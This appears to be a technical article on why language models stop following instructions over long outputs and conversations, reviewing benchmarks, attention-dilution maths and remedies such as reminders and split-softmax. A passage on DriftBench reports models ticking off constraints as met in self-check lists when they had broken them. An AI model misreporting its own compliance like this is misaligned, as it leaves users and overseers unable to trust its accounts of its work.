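*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post on Arize's company blog, reports a tenfold improvement on the benchmark in about a year, based on a new run with more recent models. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but the test is simple to score, and the gain is large enough to make the 2025 figures an unreliable guide to current models. However, the improvement is on one easy kind of instruction, including a word, which a model can follow in a single sentence. Keeping 50 sections within a length limit is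 harder because the model has to succeed 50 times.

The kind of instruction can matter more than the number. Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time and measured how often it followed each kind. It included required keywords 98% of the time but hit an exact character count only 62% of the time. If failures were independent, adding one character-count instruction would reduce the chance of a fully compliant answer about as much as adding 24 keyword instructions, since $0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$.

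To avoid this problem, Kutomanov made all the instructions alike. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check the answer at every position. He defined instruction capacity as the number of rules a model can be given while still making a set share of replacements correctly. He estimated that GPT-4o mini has a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, based on 2,958 requests with 642,430 replacements to check. The capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules at the highest density of words to replace.

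The result is precise, but it comes from a small 2024 model on an artificial task. The 95% threshold also applies to individual replacements, not to error-free texts.

Models can handle far fewer instructions when they must follow every one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) covers prompts with 10 to 160 rules, in different formats and positions. Kutomanov reports that at 80 rules, practically no answers from any of the five models were free of violations, regardless of format or position.

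Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested combinations of explicit constraints, using programs and no judge model. In her results, the chance that an answer meets all $k$ constraints falls roughly geometrically:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) \propto r^k$$

The factor $r$ ranged from 0.721 for the weakest model to 0.977 for the strongest. Most models could handle only one or two constraints with a 90% chance of full compliance, while GPT-5.5, the best, could handle about six. Vasileva points out that small failure rates are enough to produce such a decline, even if the constraints do not interfere with one another.

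The limit of six constraints is compatible with the tenfold gain on lists of hundreds of words because the limit applies to flawless answers, while the gain is in the share of words included. The town guide has only five constraints, which would be within GPT-5.5's limit for a short answer. But those five expand into 112 checks, so the number of constraints is a poor measure of how hard the guide is.

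### Which models the measurements cover

The age of the models limits what these numbers can show about a guide written at the end of 2026:

| Measurement | What grows | Strongest or newest models in it |
|---|---|---|
| LongGenBench | Length of output | GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B |
| LIFEBench | Requested length | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| VOLTBench | Number of sections | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B |
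| SEQUOR | Turns, constraints | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-235B |
| EvolIF | Turns, changes of constraint | GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| IFScale, 2025 run | Number of keywords | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Instruction capacity | Number of replacement rules | GPT-4o mini |
| Vasileva | Number of constraints | GPT-5.5 |

None of these measurements includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Only Arize's run of IFScale repeats an older test on newer models, and it predates all three models. The evidence that adherence falls extends to GPT-5.5 for the number of constraints, to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the number of turns, and only to models from 2025 for the length of a single output. It doesn't show whether a current model drifts over 50 sections, or by how much.

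A publisher can test whether a model drifts as it writes or does worse from the start when asked for a longer guide. The test is to request guides of 10, 25 and 50 sections under the same rules, several times each, and score the first ten sections separately. If those ten follow the rules equally well at all three lengths and later sections do worse, the model drifts as it writes. If the first ten are already worse in the longest version, the requested length is affecting the output from the start. The publisher should count missing sections separately, so that stopping early isn't mistaken for drift.

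## Finding out why an instruction was dropped

If section 35 of the town guide names no bus route, the omission could have several causes. The instruction may have lost influence as the text grew. The model may still be able to repeat the instruction but have followed a later request instead, such as one for shorter sections. Or it may have left the route out of section 30 and repeated the omission in later sections. These causes need different remedies, and you can tell them apart by changing one thing in the context and seeing whether the failure goes away.

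### Dilution of the prompt

Attention weights add up to one, so a prompt of fixed length competes with more and more text. Suppose the prompt has $P$ tokens and the model has written $t$ tokens since. When the model produces the next token, each attention head (one of many parallel attention calculations in a layer) gives every token $j$ in the context a score $s_j$ and converts it into a weight:

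$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If all the scores are equal, each of the $P + t$ tokens has a weight of $1/(P+t)$, and the prompt's share is

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 200-token prompt makes up 50% of the tokens in context after 200 tokens of output, 9% after 2,000 and 1% after 20,000. This shrinkage is called dilution.

Trained models do not attend uniformly. If a head scores every prompt token higher than the other tokens by an amount $\Delta$, the share becomes

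$$\frac{P e^{\Delta}}{P e^{\Delta} + t}$$

With $\Delta = 4.6$, each prompt token has about 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the prompt's share after 20,000 tokens is back at 50%. The uniform formula therefore describes the drop in the prompt's share that a model has to offset. Finding out how well a model does this requires measurement.

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), such as "Always reply in French." To test a round, they replaced the other copy's message with a standard question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B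 gradually stopped following its own system prompt and even began to follow the other copy's.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the text, the share would have declined smoothly regardless of turns. The result suggests that attention to the system prompt might fall less when a guide is written in a single answer than when it is written over 50 turns. But the published curves come from one attention head and 12 conversations, on a different model from the one whose drift Li and colleagues measured. They say that they observed drift and falling attention together but did not show that one caused the other. They then tried to reduce drift by raising attention to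 the system prompt, a method they call split-softmax.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) directly measures the prompt's influence on the hidden state. It appends the same human-written text to two different prompts and compares the hidden states at the same point in that text. Because the appended text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. If the model wrote its own continuations, differences between them would also affect the hidden states.

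The difference faded roughly as a power law:

$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Beyond the first layers, trained models had an $\alpha$ of about 0.55 to 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference shrinks to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. Replacing the whole prompt with an unrelated sentence left a larger difference than changing one word, but the difference faded at almost the same rate ($\alpha$ was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively, in a late layer of one model).

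When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens to offset dilution, much of the fading disappeared. This is stronger evidence that dilution causes fading than a correlation between attention and drift would be. But the evidence comes from small models, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and texts of at most about 2,000 tokens. The models in the fading measurements had also not been trained to follow instructions. The later text was mostly unrelated to the prompt, so attending to the prompt would have helped little in predicting it. By contrast, the bus-route instruction is highly relevant when a model is about to write section 35 of the guide.

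Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost in proportion to $1/t$. This upper limit is informative only when $t$ is far larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, the typical gap was 17 to 18. With a 200-token prompt, the limit is then informative only far beyond four billion tokens, so the theorem doesn't predict how quickly the prompt's influence fades over a guide of 18,000 tokens.

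Attention weights alone are a poor way to tell whether an instruction is affecting the output. Many trained models put a large weight on the first token of the context, whatever it is, which can make attention to the prompt look high even though that token carries none of the prompt's content. Even a high weight on the instruction itself doesn't prove that the instruction is having an effect. An instruction with a low weight may still have one, because information can also reach the current position indirectly, through later tokens that have already absorbed some of it.

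A model keeps following some instructions because the text it has already written shows it how. Xiang let two small models write freely and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a stretch of the new text which of two prompts had started it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences between the prompts in detail, wording or genre, but it identified the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A model that has written a page in French is continuing French text. Similarly, 34 sections in the third person may lead the model to write the 35th that way, whereas a rule that applies only to every fifth section leaves fewer examples in the text. That could help explain why models followed periodic instructions least often in LongGenBench, though nobody has tested this there.

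### Instructions the model can still repeat

A model can break an instruction that it can repeat word for word. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs. Each brief has a list of forbidden moves and five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. Seven models wrote research proposals from these briefs. In the main condition, which had six turns, the user pressed for improvements after the first proposal, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component," and asked for a final version in the sixth turn. In a neutral condition, the user only wrote "Continue" between the first proposal and the final one.

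For the restatement probe, Kruthof copied the conversation after each of the first five turns and asked the model in the copy to restate the objective, the constraints and the forbidden moves. The answer never entered the original conversation, so it could not act as a reminder. Average accuracy on the last probe was 97.3%, and most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that were cut off by an output limit. Every answer that was not cut off reproduced at least 80% of the brief.

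Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model passed this probe and a judge model found at least one hard constraint stretched or violated in the final proposal. The rates depended heavily on the judge:

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
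| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges differ so much because most proposals sit near the cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 4, anything below 4 counts as a failure, and about 85% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus on average, which was enough to turn many passes into failures. The judges agreed much better on the effect of pressure. Opus's average adherence score fell from 3.77 for proposals written in a single turn to 3.45 for those written under pressure, and GPT-5.4's fell from 3.24 to 2.90.

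Most of the failures were also mild. Under Opus, 91% of the "knows but violates" runs scored 3, meaning the model stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Even Llama 3.3 70B, with a rate of 93.4%, failed to satisfy only about 15% of the individual constraints. The headline rate is high partly because one stretched constraint is enough to fail a whole proposal.

Human ratings suggest that Opus was too lenient. People and the judge model assessed the same 486 constraints in 78 proposals. People found 27 clear violations, while the judge found none. When stretched constraints are included, people flagged 61 and the judge 26. Across all 109 proposals that people rated, the share with at least one clear violation was 7.7% after a single turn and 36.6% under pressure. The raters were three volunteers and Kruthof, and they did not know which model or condition had produced each proposal.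 Their ratings support a real effect of pressure, although most proposals produced under pressure had no clear violations.

If a model can list a rule when given the restatement probe, the rule hasn't fallen out of its context. But the probe asks about the rule directly, which draws more attention to it than an ordinary request to write the next section would, so a rule could be easy to recall and still have too little influence during writing. In DriftBench, though, dilution is unlikely to be the main cause, because the conversations filled at most 6.3% of a model's context window, and adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure than after the same number of neutral turns.

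A conflict with the latest request is a more likely cause. When a user asks for another component, it may not fit the budget, and some models may give the newer request priority. Kruthof leaves open whether the failures come from this prioritization, a tendency to please the user, or a preference for impressive proposals. GPT-5.4's low violation rate shows at least that the requests did not make violations unavoidable.

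In a further condition, Kruthof had the model restate the brief after turns 2 and 4, with mixed results. The rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B and, under the stricter GPT-5.4 judge, from 98.7% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If forgetting had been the main problem, restating the brief should have helped more consistently.

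Asking the model whether it kept the rules is even less informative. Each final proposal was supposed to include a checklist of the constraints. In the multi-turn conditions with pressure, a judge found 282 cases where one of the five commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint. The model's checklist included that constraint in up to 229 of these cases. The model marked it as met in 223 and flagged it in none.

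A model that often fails after several turns may have been failing before the user applied any pressure. When Opus scored each turn separately, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite already fell short in 42.1% of its first proposals, before the user had asked for any improvement. The figure rose to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. In a small pilot with programming tasks, the same model failed 16 of 20 runs under pressure, close to its rate on research proposals, but it also failed 19 of 20 single-turn runs, so pressure did not cause those failures. Every diagnosis therefore needs a baseline from a short, simple request.

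### Errors already in the text

An early mistake can become an example for the rest of the output. To separate this effect from length, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

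The experimenters then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlling the share of errors. When all of these answers were correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the conversation. The experimenters isolated the effect of errors by comparing histories of the same length with different error rates.

Both effects appeared. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect under the same conditions. But accuracy fell for large and small models alike as the experimenters put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue the patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

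When the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed it from the context after each turn. Training may also have contributed, because these models had learned from rewards for correct results as well as from predicting text. The experiment doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

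Telling a model to check its earlier answers worked less well. The Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their steps, improved in the early turns, but checking made their answers so long that they ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, did help. With a smaller window, Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer, presumably because the context contained fewer of its own mistakes. Dropping earlier turns works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them. In the town guide, however, a window of five sections would remove old mistakes but could also remove the only mention of the founding date.

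Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These are estimates based on descriptions of failed runs, and nobody tested them by changing the runs' histories.

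*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) divides a long task into parts that can fail separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a list of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the context.

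The parts failed in different ways, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. After step 200, the rate of first errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step. In some of these errors the model failed to recognise an old code, and in others it reported a new code as a duplicate. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. Any effect of the inserted text on copying and adding was much smaller.

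To find out what the count depended on, Serval edited one of the model's earlier answers to make the count too high by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a program stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The model had evidently been taking the number from its previous answer rather than recalculating it from the records.

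The town guide could fail in a similar way. If the model numbers two sections 21, every later number is one too low, and a bus route meant for the 25th section ends up in the 26th, even though the model may still be following the rule about every fifth section. Changing the second 21 to 22 and regenerating the sections after it would show whether the count was the problem. The result comes from one small model and a count that only rises by one, so it shows what to test for but not how often current models make such errors.

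### Does drift level off?

Dilution and self-conditioning both suggest that long conversations keep getting worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that drift instead settles at a stable level. They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that fits the user's goal. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

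$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the tested model's probability for token $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

In one experiment, three open-weight models had to keep to exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words while the user made increasingly contrary requests. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model instead of continuing to grow. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the estimated level for LLaMA 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

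Dongre and colleagues explain the plateau with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has strayed too far. To estimate it, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the stable level is $-a/b$. But random variation around a constant level also gives a negative $b$, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. So the fit is evidence of a stable level over these few turns, but not of a mechanism that corrects the model.

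The measure is also a poor guide to whether a model follows individual instructions, because a model can word its output differently from GPT-4.1 without breaking any rule. It can also break a rule by writing four bullet points in output that otherwise closely resembles GPT-4.1's. If the divergence is stable, the model may still be breaking the same instruction at a steady rate.

DriftBench's results only partly match the plateau. The adherence of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell at turn 2 and then stayed roughly level until turn 5, but the model's proposals kept growing more complicated. SEQUOR found that adherence fell over 50 turns even when the number of constraints stayed the same. Ten turns may be too few to show a slow decline.

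The shape of the curve is not enough to identify the cause either. If attention is uniform, a 200-token prompt's share of it falls by 41 percentage points between 200 and 2,000 tokens of output, but by only 8 points over the next 18,000. Dilution could therefore produce an early drop followed by a plateau, but a conflict with a request at turn 2 could produce a similar curve.

### Testing a single failure

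For the missing bus route, a publisher could begin by asking for section 35 on its own several times. If the model often omits the route even then, the length of the guide is not the main problem. If it succeeds, the publisher can run the restatement probe in a copy of the conversation, and then have the model write section 35 after three different histories:

- **Short and correct:** the original instructions and sections 30 to 34, with the bus route in section 30.
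- **Long and correct:** the instructions and all 34 earlier sections, with every bus route in place.
- **Long and faulty:** the same 34 sections, but with no bus routes in sections 20, 25 and 30.

Suppose the model names the route in 96%, 90% and 60% of runs respectively. Length then lowers the rate by 6 percentage points, and the earlier errors lower it by a further 30. For an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, the publisher needs about 32 runs of each version; for the smaller difference, it needs about 280. A quick test can therefore detect a strong effect of earlier errors but will probably miss a weak effect of length.

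When editing the history, it is safer to keep the model's own 34 sections and add or remove only the sentences about bus routes. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last, and found that a single handoff could shift performance. If the publisher replaced the 34 sections with text by a different writer, the new style could also affect section 35.

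A reminder just before section 35 may fix the problem without revealing its cause. Reminders corrected the wrong count in Serval's experiment, where the model was copying a false number. They also reduced violations for some models in DriftBench, where the instructions were still easy to recall, and they should help against dilution too.

Contradictions need a separate test. In logic problems with several turns, a model's accumulated commitments can become impossible to satisfy together, or they can remain compatible while its new answer breaks one of them. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* found that, across 816 problems and four open-weight models, the second kind of failure made up most of the errors that remained after automatic repair. In the guide, the list of recorded facts may be consistent while section 20 gives a founding date that differs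 from the one listed, so checking only the list would miss the error.

The table lists these tests. More than one cause can affect the same output, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction fails from the start | Request one section on its own, several times; it still fails | The task is too hard for the model, or the instruction or its check is unclear |
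| The model ignores a rule from early in a conversation | Ask for the rules in a copy of the conversation; the model cannot list them | The rule has dropped out of the context |
| The model can list the rule but breaks it after a new request | Replace the later requests with "Continue"; the rule holds | Conflict with a later request |
| Adherence falls although the earlier text is correct | Compare a short correct history with a long correct one; the long one does worse | Length, possibly through dilution |
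| One failure leads to more of the same kind | Correct the earlier failures and generate the next section again; it improves | Self-conditioning |
| Every later item is off by the same amount | Correct the last number in the text; later items fall into place | A wrong value carried forward |
| A section contradicts an earlier fact | Compare the section with the recorded facts; the facts agree with one another but not with the section | The model departed from a consistent record |
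| The output ends early or skips sections | Request the missing sections separately; the model writes them correctly | A limit on output length, or output lengths learned in training |

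## Repeating instructions and managing the context

Someone who uses a model through a chat window or a provider's interface can change only the text the model reads. They can still decide where to put the instructions, how to format them, when to repeat them, which parts of the history to delete, and when to start again from a summary. The right choice depends on why the instruction failed. Repetition can strengthen a rule that has lost influence, while deletion removes earlier mistakes that the model might copy.

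### Position and format

Chat systems usually accept instructions in two places, the system prompt and the user's message. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav compared them by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote each list as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and ran every combination 20 times.

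With a list of 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules met by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.1 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The 1.8-point drop is doubtful because the confidence intervals appear to treat all the checks in one essay as independent.

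Format usually mattered less. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, and the larger Qwen model scored 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose rate of following the rules was 18.1 points lower when 40 rules were written as prose. Many of its failed responses contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules, with no essay. Plain text also takes the fewest tokens. In a reference text from a second experiment by Eliav, prose took 22% more tokens than plain text, Markdown 26% more and a table 37% more.

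The number of rules had a much larger effect than either choice. With 10 rules, 59% to 94% of essays had no violations, depending on the model. With 40 rules, only 9% to 31% did. It may therefore help to show the model a rule only where it applies. In Anthropic's programming agent, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a rule can name a set of files, and the software adds the rule to the context only when the agent opens or edits one of them. In the town guide, the bus-route rule concerns 10 of the 50 sections and could stay out of the context for the other 40 if the publisher has the model write one section at a time.

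The order of the rules can matter too. Kutomanov cites one study in which models of different sizes did better when the hardest constraints came first. In another study he cites, GPT-4 more often followed the early items on a list, while LLaMA3-8B more often followed the late ones. A publisher could try putting the length limit first, but would have to test the order on the model it uses.

When a rule changes, editing or deleting the old version is safer than adding a new one below it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the agent may follow either of two conflicting rules, regardless of which comes later in the context. A clear replacement can work well late in a conversation. In SEQUOR, models followed new constraints even at turn 41.

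### Repeating the requirements

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of repeating instructions. It uses 71 conversations in which a user asks questions about images for up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user adds up to six rules about the form of the answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, and each rule applies until the conversation ends. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed an average of 81% of the rules at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20, when more rules applied.

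When Epstein and colleagues also listed all the active rules at the end of the context, adherence over all turns rose by 22.3 points on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 47.3% to 73.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 77.1% to 97.4%. The rules were the same in both versions, so the gain came from repeating them, but the repetition also gathered rules from many turns into one list. The town guide's rules are already together in the prompt, so repeating them may help less.

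Many answers still broke a rule. The models answered each question four times, and the share of turns in which all four answers followed every rule rose only from 16% to 43%. This is partly because small failure rates compound. With six rules, four answers must pass 24 checks, and a model that follows each rule 97.4% of the time would pass them all only about half the time if failures were independent ($0.974^{24} \approx 0.53$).

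*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested reminders in single answers. It added an unrelated task, such as a trivia question, a maths problem or an article to summarise, to each of 90 IFEval prompts. Without the extra task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed the formatting instruction in 86% to 89% of cases. The extra task lowered this by 1 to 20 percentage points. Compliance was 90% to 100% with a second version of the prompt, which put the instruction under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it.

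The reminder alone cannot explain the improvement, because the second version also left out the original writing task. With a trivia question added, answers averaged 248 tokens, against 558 in the first version. The second version also made the scope of some instructions clearer. One original prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and wrote the summary after it. Mittal's program counted this as a failure, although a reader could reasonably take the instruction to apply only to the song.

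Compliance fell most for requirements due at the end of an answer. Adding one maths problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models, but no model became worse at avoiding forbidden words. Mittal used only six prompts for each kind of instruction, so the exact figures are uncertain. The proposed explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase requires an action long after the instruction. Another possible explanation, suggested by the rap song, is that when a prompt contains two tasks, it may be unclear where the closing phrase belongs. If the town guide has to end with a particular sentence, the publisher can avoid both problems by giving that instruction with the request for section 50.

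A further experiment isolates the effect of the reminder better. Mittal combined one, two, three or five formatting rules with up to three maths problems, and tested each combination with and without a general reminder at the end of the prompt. With the reminder, the share of answers that met every rule rose by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Individual combinations varied from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss, but each had only ten prompts, so a 30-point change means three prompts. A general reminder therefore seems to help a little on average when several rules apply. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule but did not test it.

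### Restarting from a summary

Users often reveal what they want over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by dividing 600 complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the other details one turn at a time.

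Laban and colleagues found that fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived whole. When the models received all the pieces as a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction across two turns was enough to lower scores. Models often attempted a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those attempts even after the user had supplied the missing details.

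They tested two remedies on programming, database, maths and software-command tasks. In the first, every user message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the second, the user restated everything in a final message and the model tried once more.

| What the model read | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
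| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, 44% for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% and 18%. The second and last rows are the most useful comparison for deciding whether to restart. The final message lists the whole task in both, but in the last row the model also reads the earlier conversation, including its own premature answers. With that history in the context, scores were 18 points lower for GPT-4o mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o. Starting a new conversation with the complete list therefore worked much better than adding the list to the old one.

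These are older models, and most of the tasks have one correct answer. A town guide is different because the earlier text is part of the product. If the publisher starts a new conversation after section 34 to remove old mistakes from the context, as Sinha and colleagues' sliding window did, it must still include the instructions, the founding date, the assigned bus routes and the number of the next section.

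Correct history does not need to be deleted just because it is long. In Eliav's second experiment, all five models answered at least 98% of questions about facts in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, several times the length of the guide. Finding a fact on request is easier than following a rule unprompted, but the result suggests that a model can find the founding date in the guide despite its length. Errors, abandoned drafts and outdated instructions are stronger reasons to delete text.

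Software can also do the summarising. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, describes a system that condenses the chat history in the background so that it does not fill the context window. A summary can omit a rule, so it is safer to keep the instructions word for word and condense only the conversation.

### Raising attention to the instruction

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can raise attention to an instruction without adding any text. Split-softmax, the method of Li and colleagues, changes each attention head's weights in four steps:

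1. Calculate the attention weights $a_j$ as usual.
2. Add up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get the prompt's share, $\pi$.
3. Choose an exponent $k$ between 0 and 1 and replace the share with $\pi^k$, which is larger.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they still add up to one:

$$a'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, a_j & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, a_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

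If the prompt has 10% of the attention and $k = 0.5$, its share rises to about 32%. Each prompt token's weight becomes 3.2 times as large, and every other weight shrinks by about a quarter. If the prompt has only 1%, its share rises tenfold to 10%, so the method has a stronger effect where the prompt has lost more attention. Setting $k = 1$ leaves the weights unchanged.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and amplified the difference between the two sets of token probabilities. All three lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and more so when applied more strongly. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least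 as well as the others. It worked better than repetition in the early turns but worse later on. Classifier-free guidance was very effective in the first round but much less so afterwards.

Split-softmax raises every token of the system prompt in the same proportion. Attention steering can instead target tokens that the user has marked, such as the sentence about bus routes. One way is to add a constant $b$ to the marked tokens' scores before the head converts scores into weights. If the marked tokens had a share $m$ of the attention, their new share is

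$$m' = \frac{m\,e^b}{m\,e^b + 1 - m}$$

With $b = 2.3$, a share of 0.2% becomes about 2%. This reduces the share of everything else in the context, including the other rules, so marking all the rules amounts to boosting the whole prompt again. Li and colleagues boosted whole prompts, as did Xiang, so their experiments do not show how well boosting a single rule would work.

Xiang's method makes the boost grow with the text. For a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ further tokens, it adds roughly

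$$s \ln \frac{P+t}{P}$$

to the attention scores of the prompt tokens, where $s$ sets the strength. If attention is otherwise uniform, this raises a 200-token prompt's share after 20,000 tokens from 1% to about 9% with $s = 0.5$, and to about 50% with $s = 1$.

In a late layer of a trained model with 160 million parameters, $s = 0.5$ lowered the fading exponent $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.48, so the prompt's influence lasted longer. An equal boost to the text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.63. Boosting the prompt also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by 2.6%. At $s = 1$, the exponent fell to 0.25 but perplexity rose by 16.1%. Perplexity would probably rise less for a guide, because its text depends on the prompt.

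Xiang also told two small Qwen models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. With $s = 0.5$, the share of answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the smaller model. For the larger one, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. But the models also began to repeat the instruction in their answers. In a town guide, this could put a sentence about the publisher's bus-route policy into a section about the museum.

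For the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as a growing one of the same average strength and caused less echoing. In conversations of eight turns, the growing boost again did no better than a constant one. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra attention itself, so there is little reason to prefer the more complicated formula. An instruction to write in French is easier to keep following than one to include a bus route in every fifth section, because all the earlier text serves as an example.

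### Reminders for the town guide

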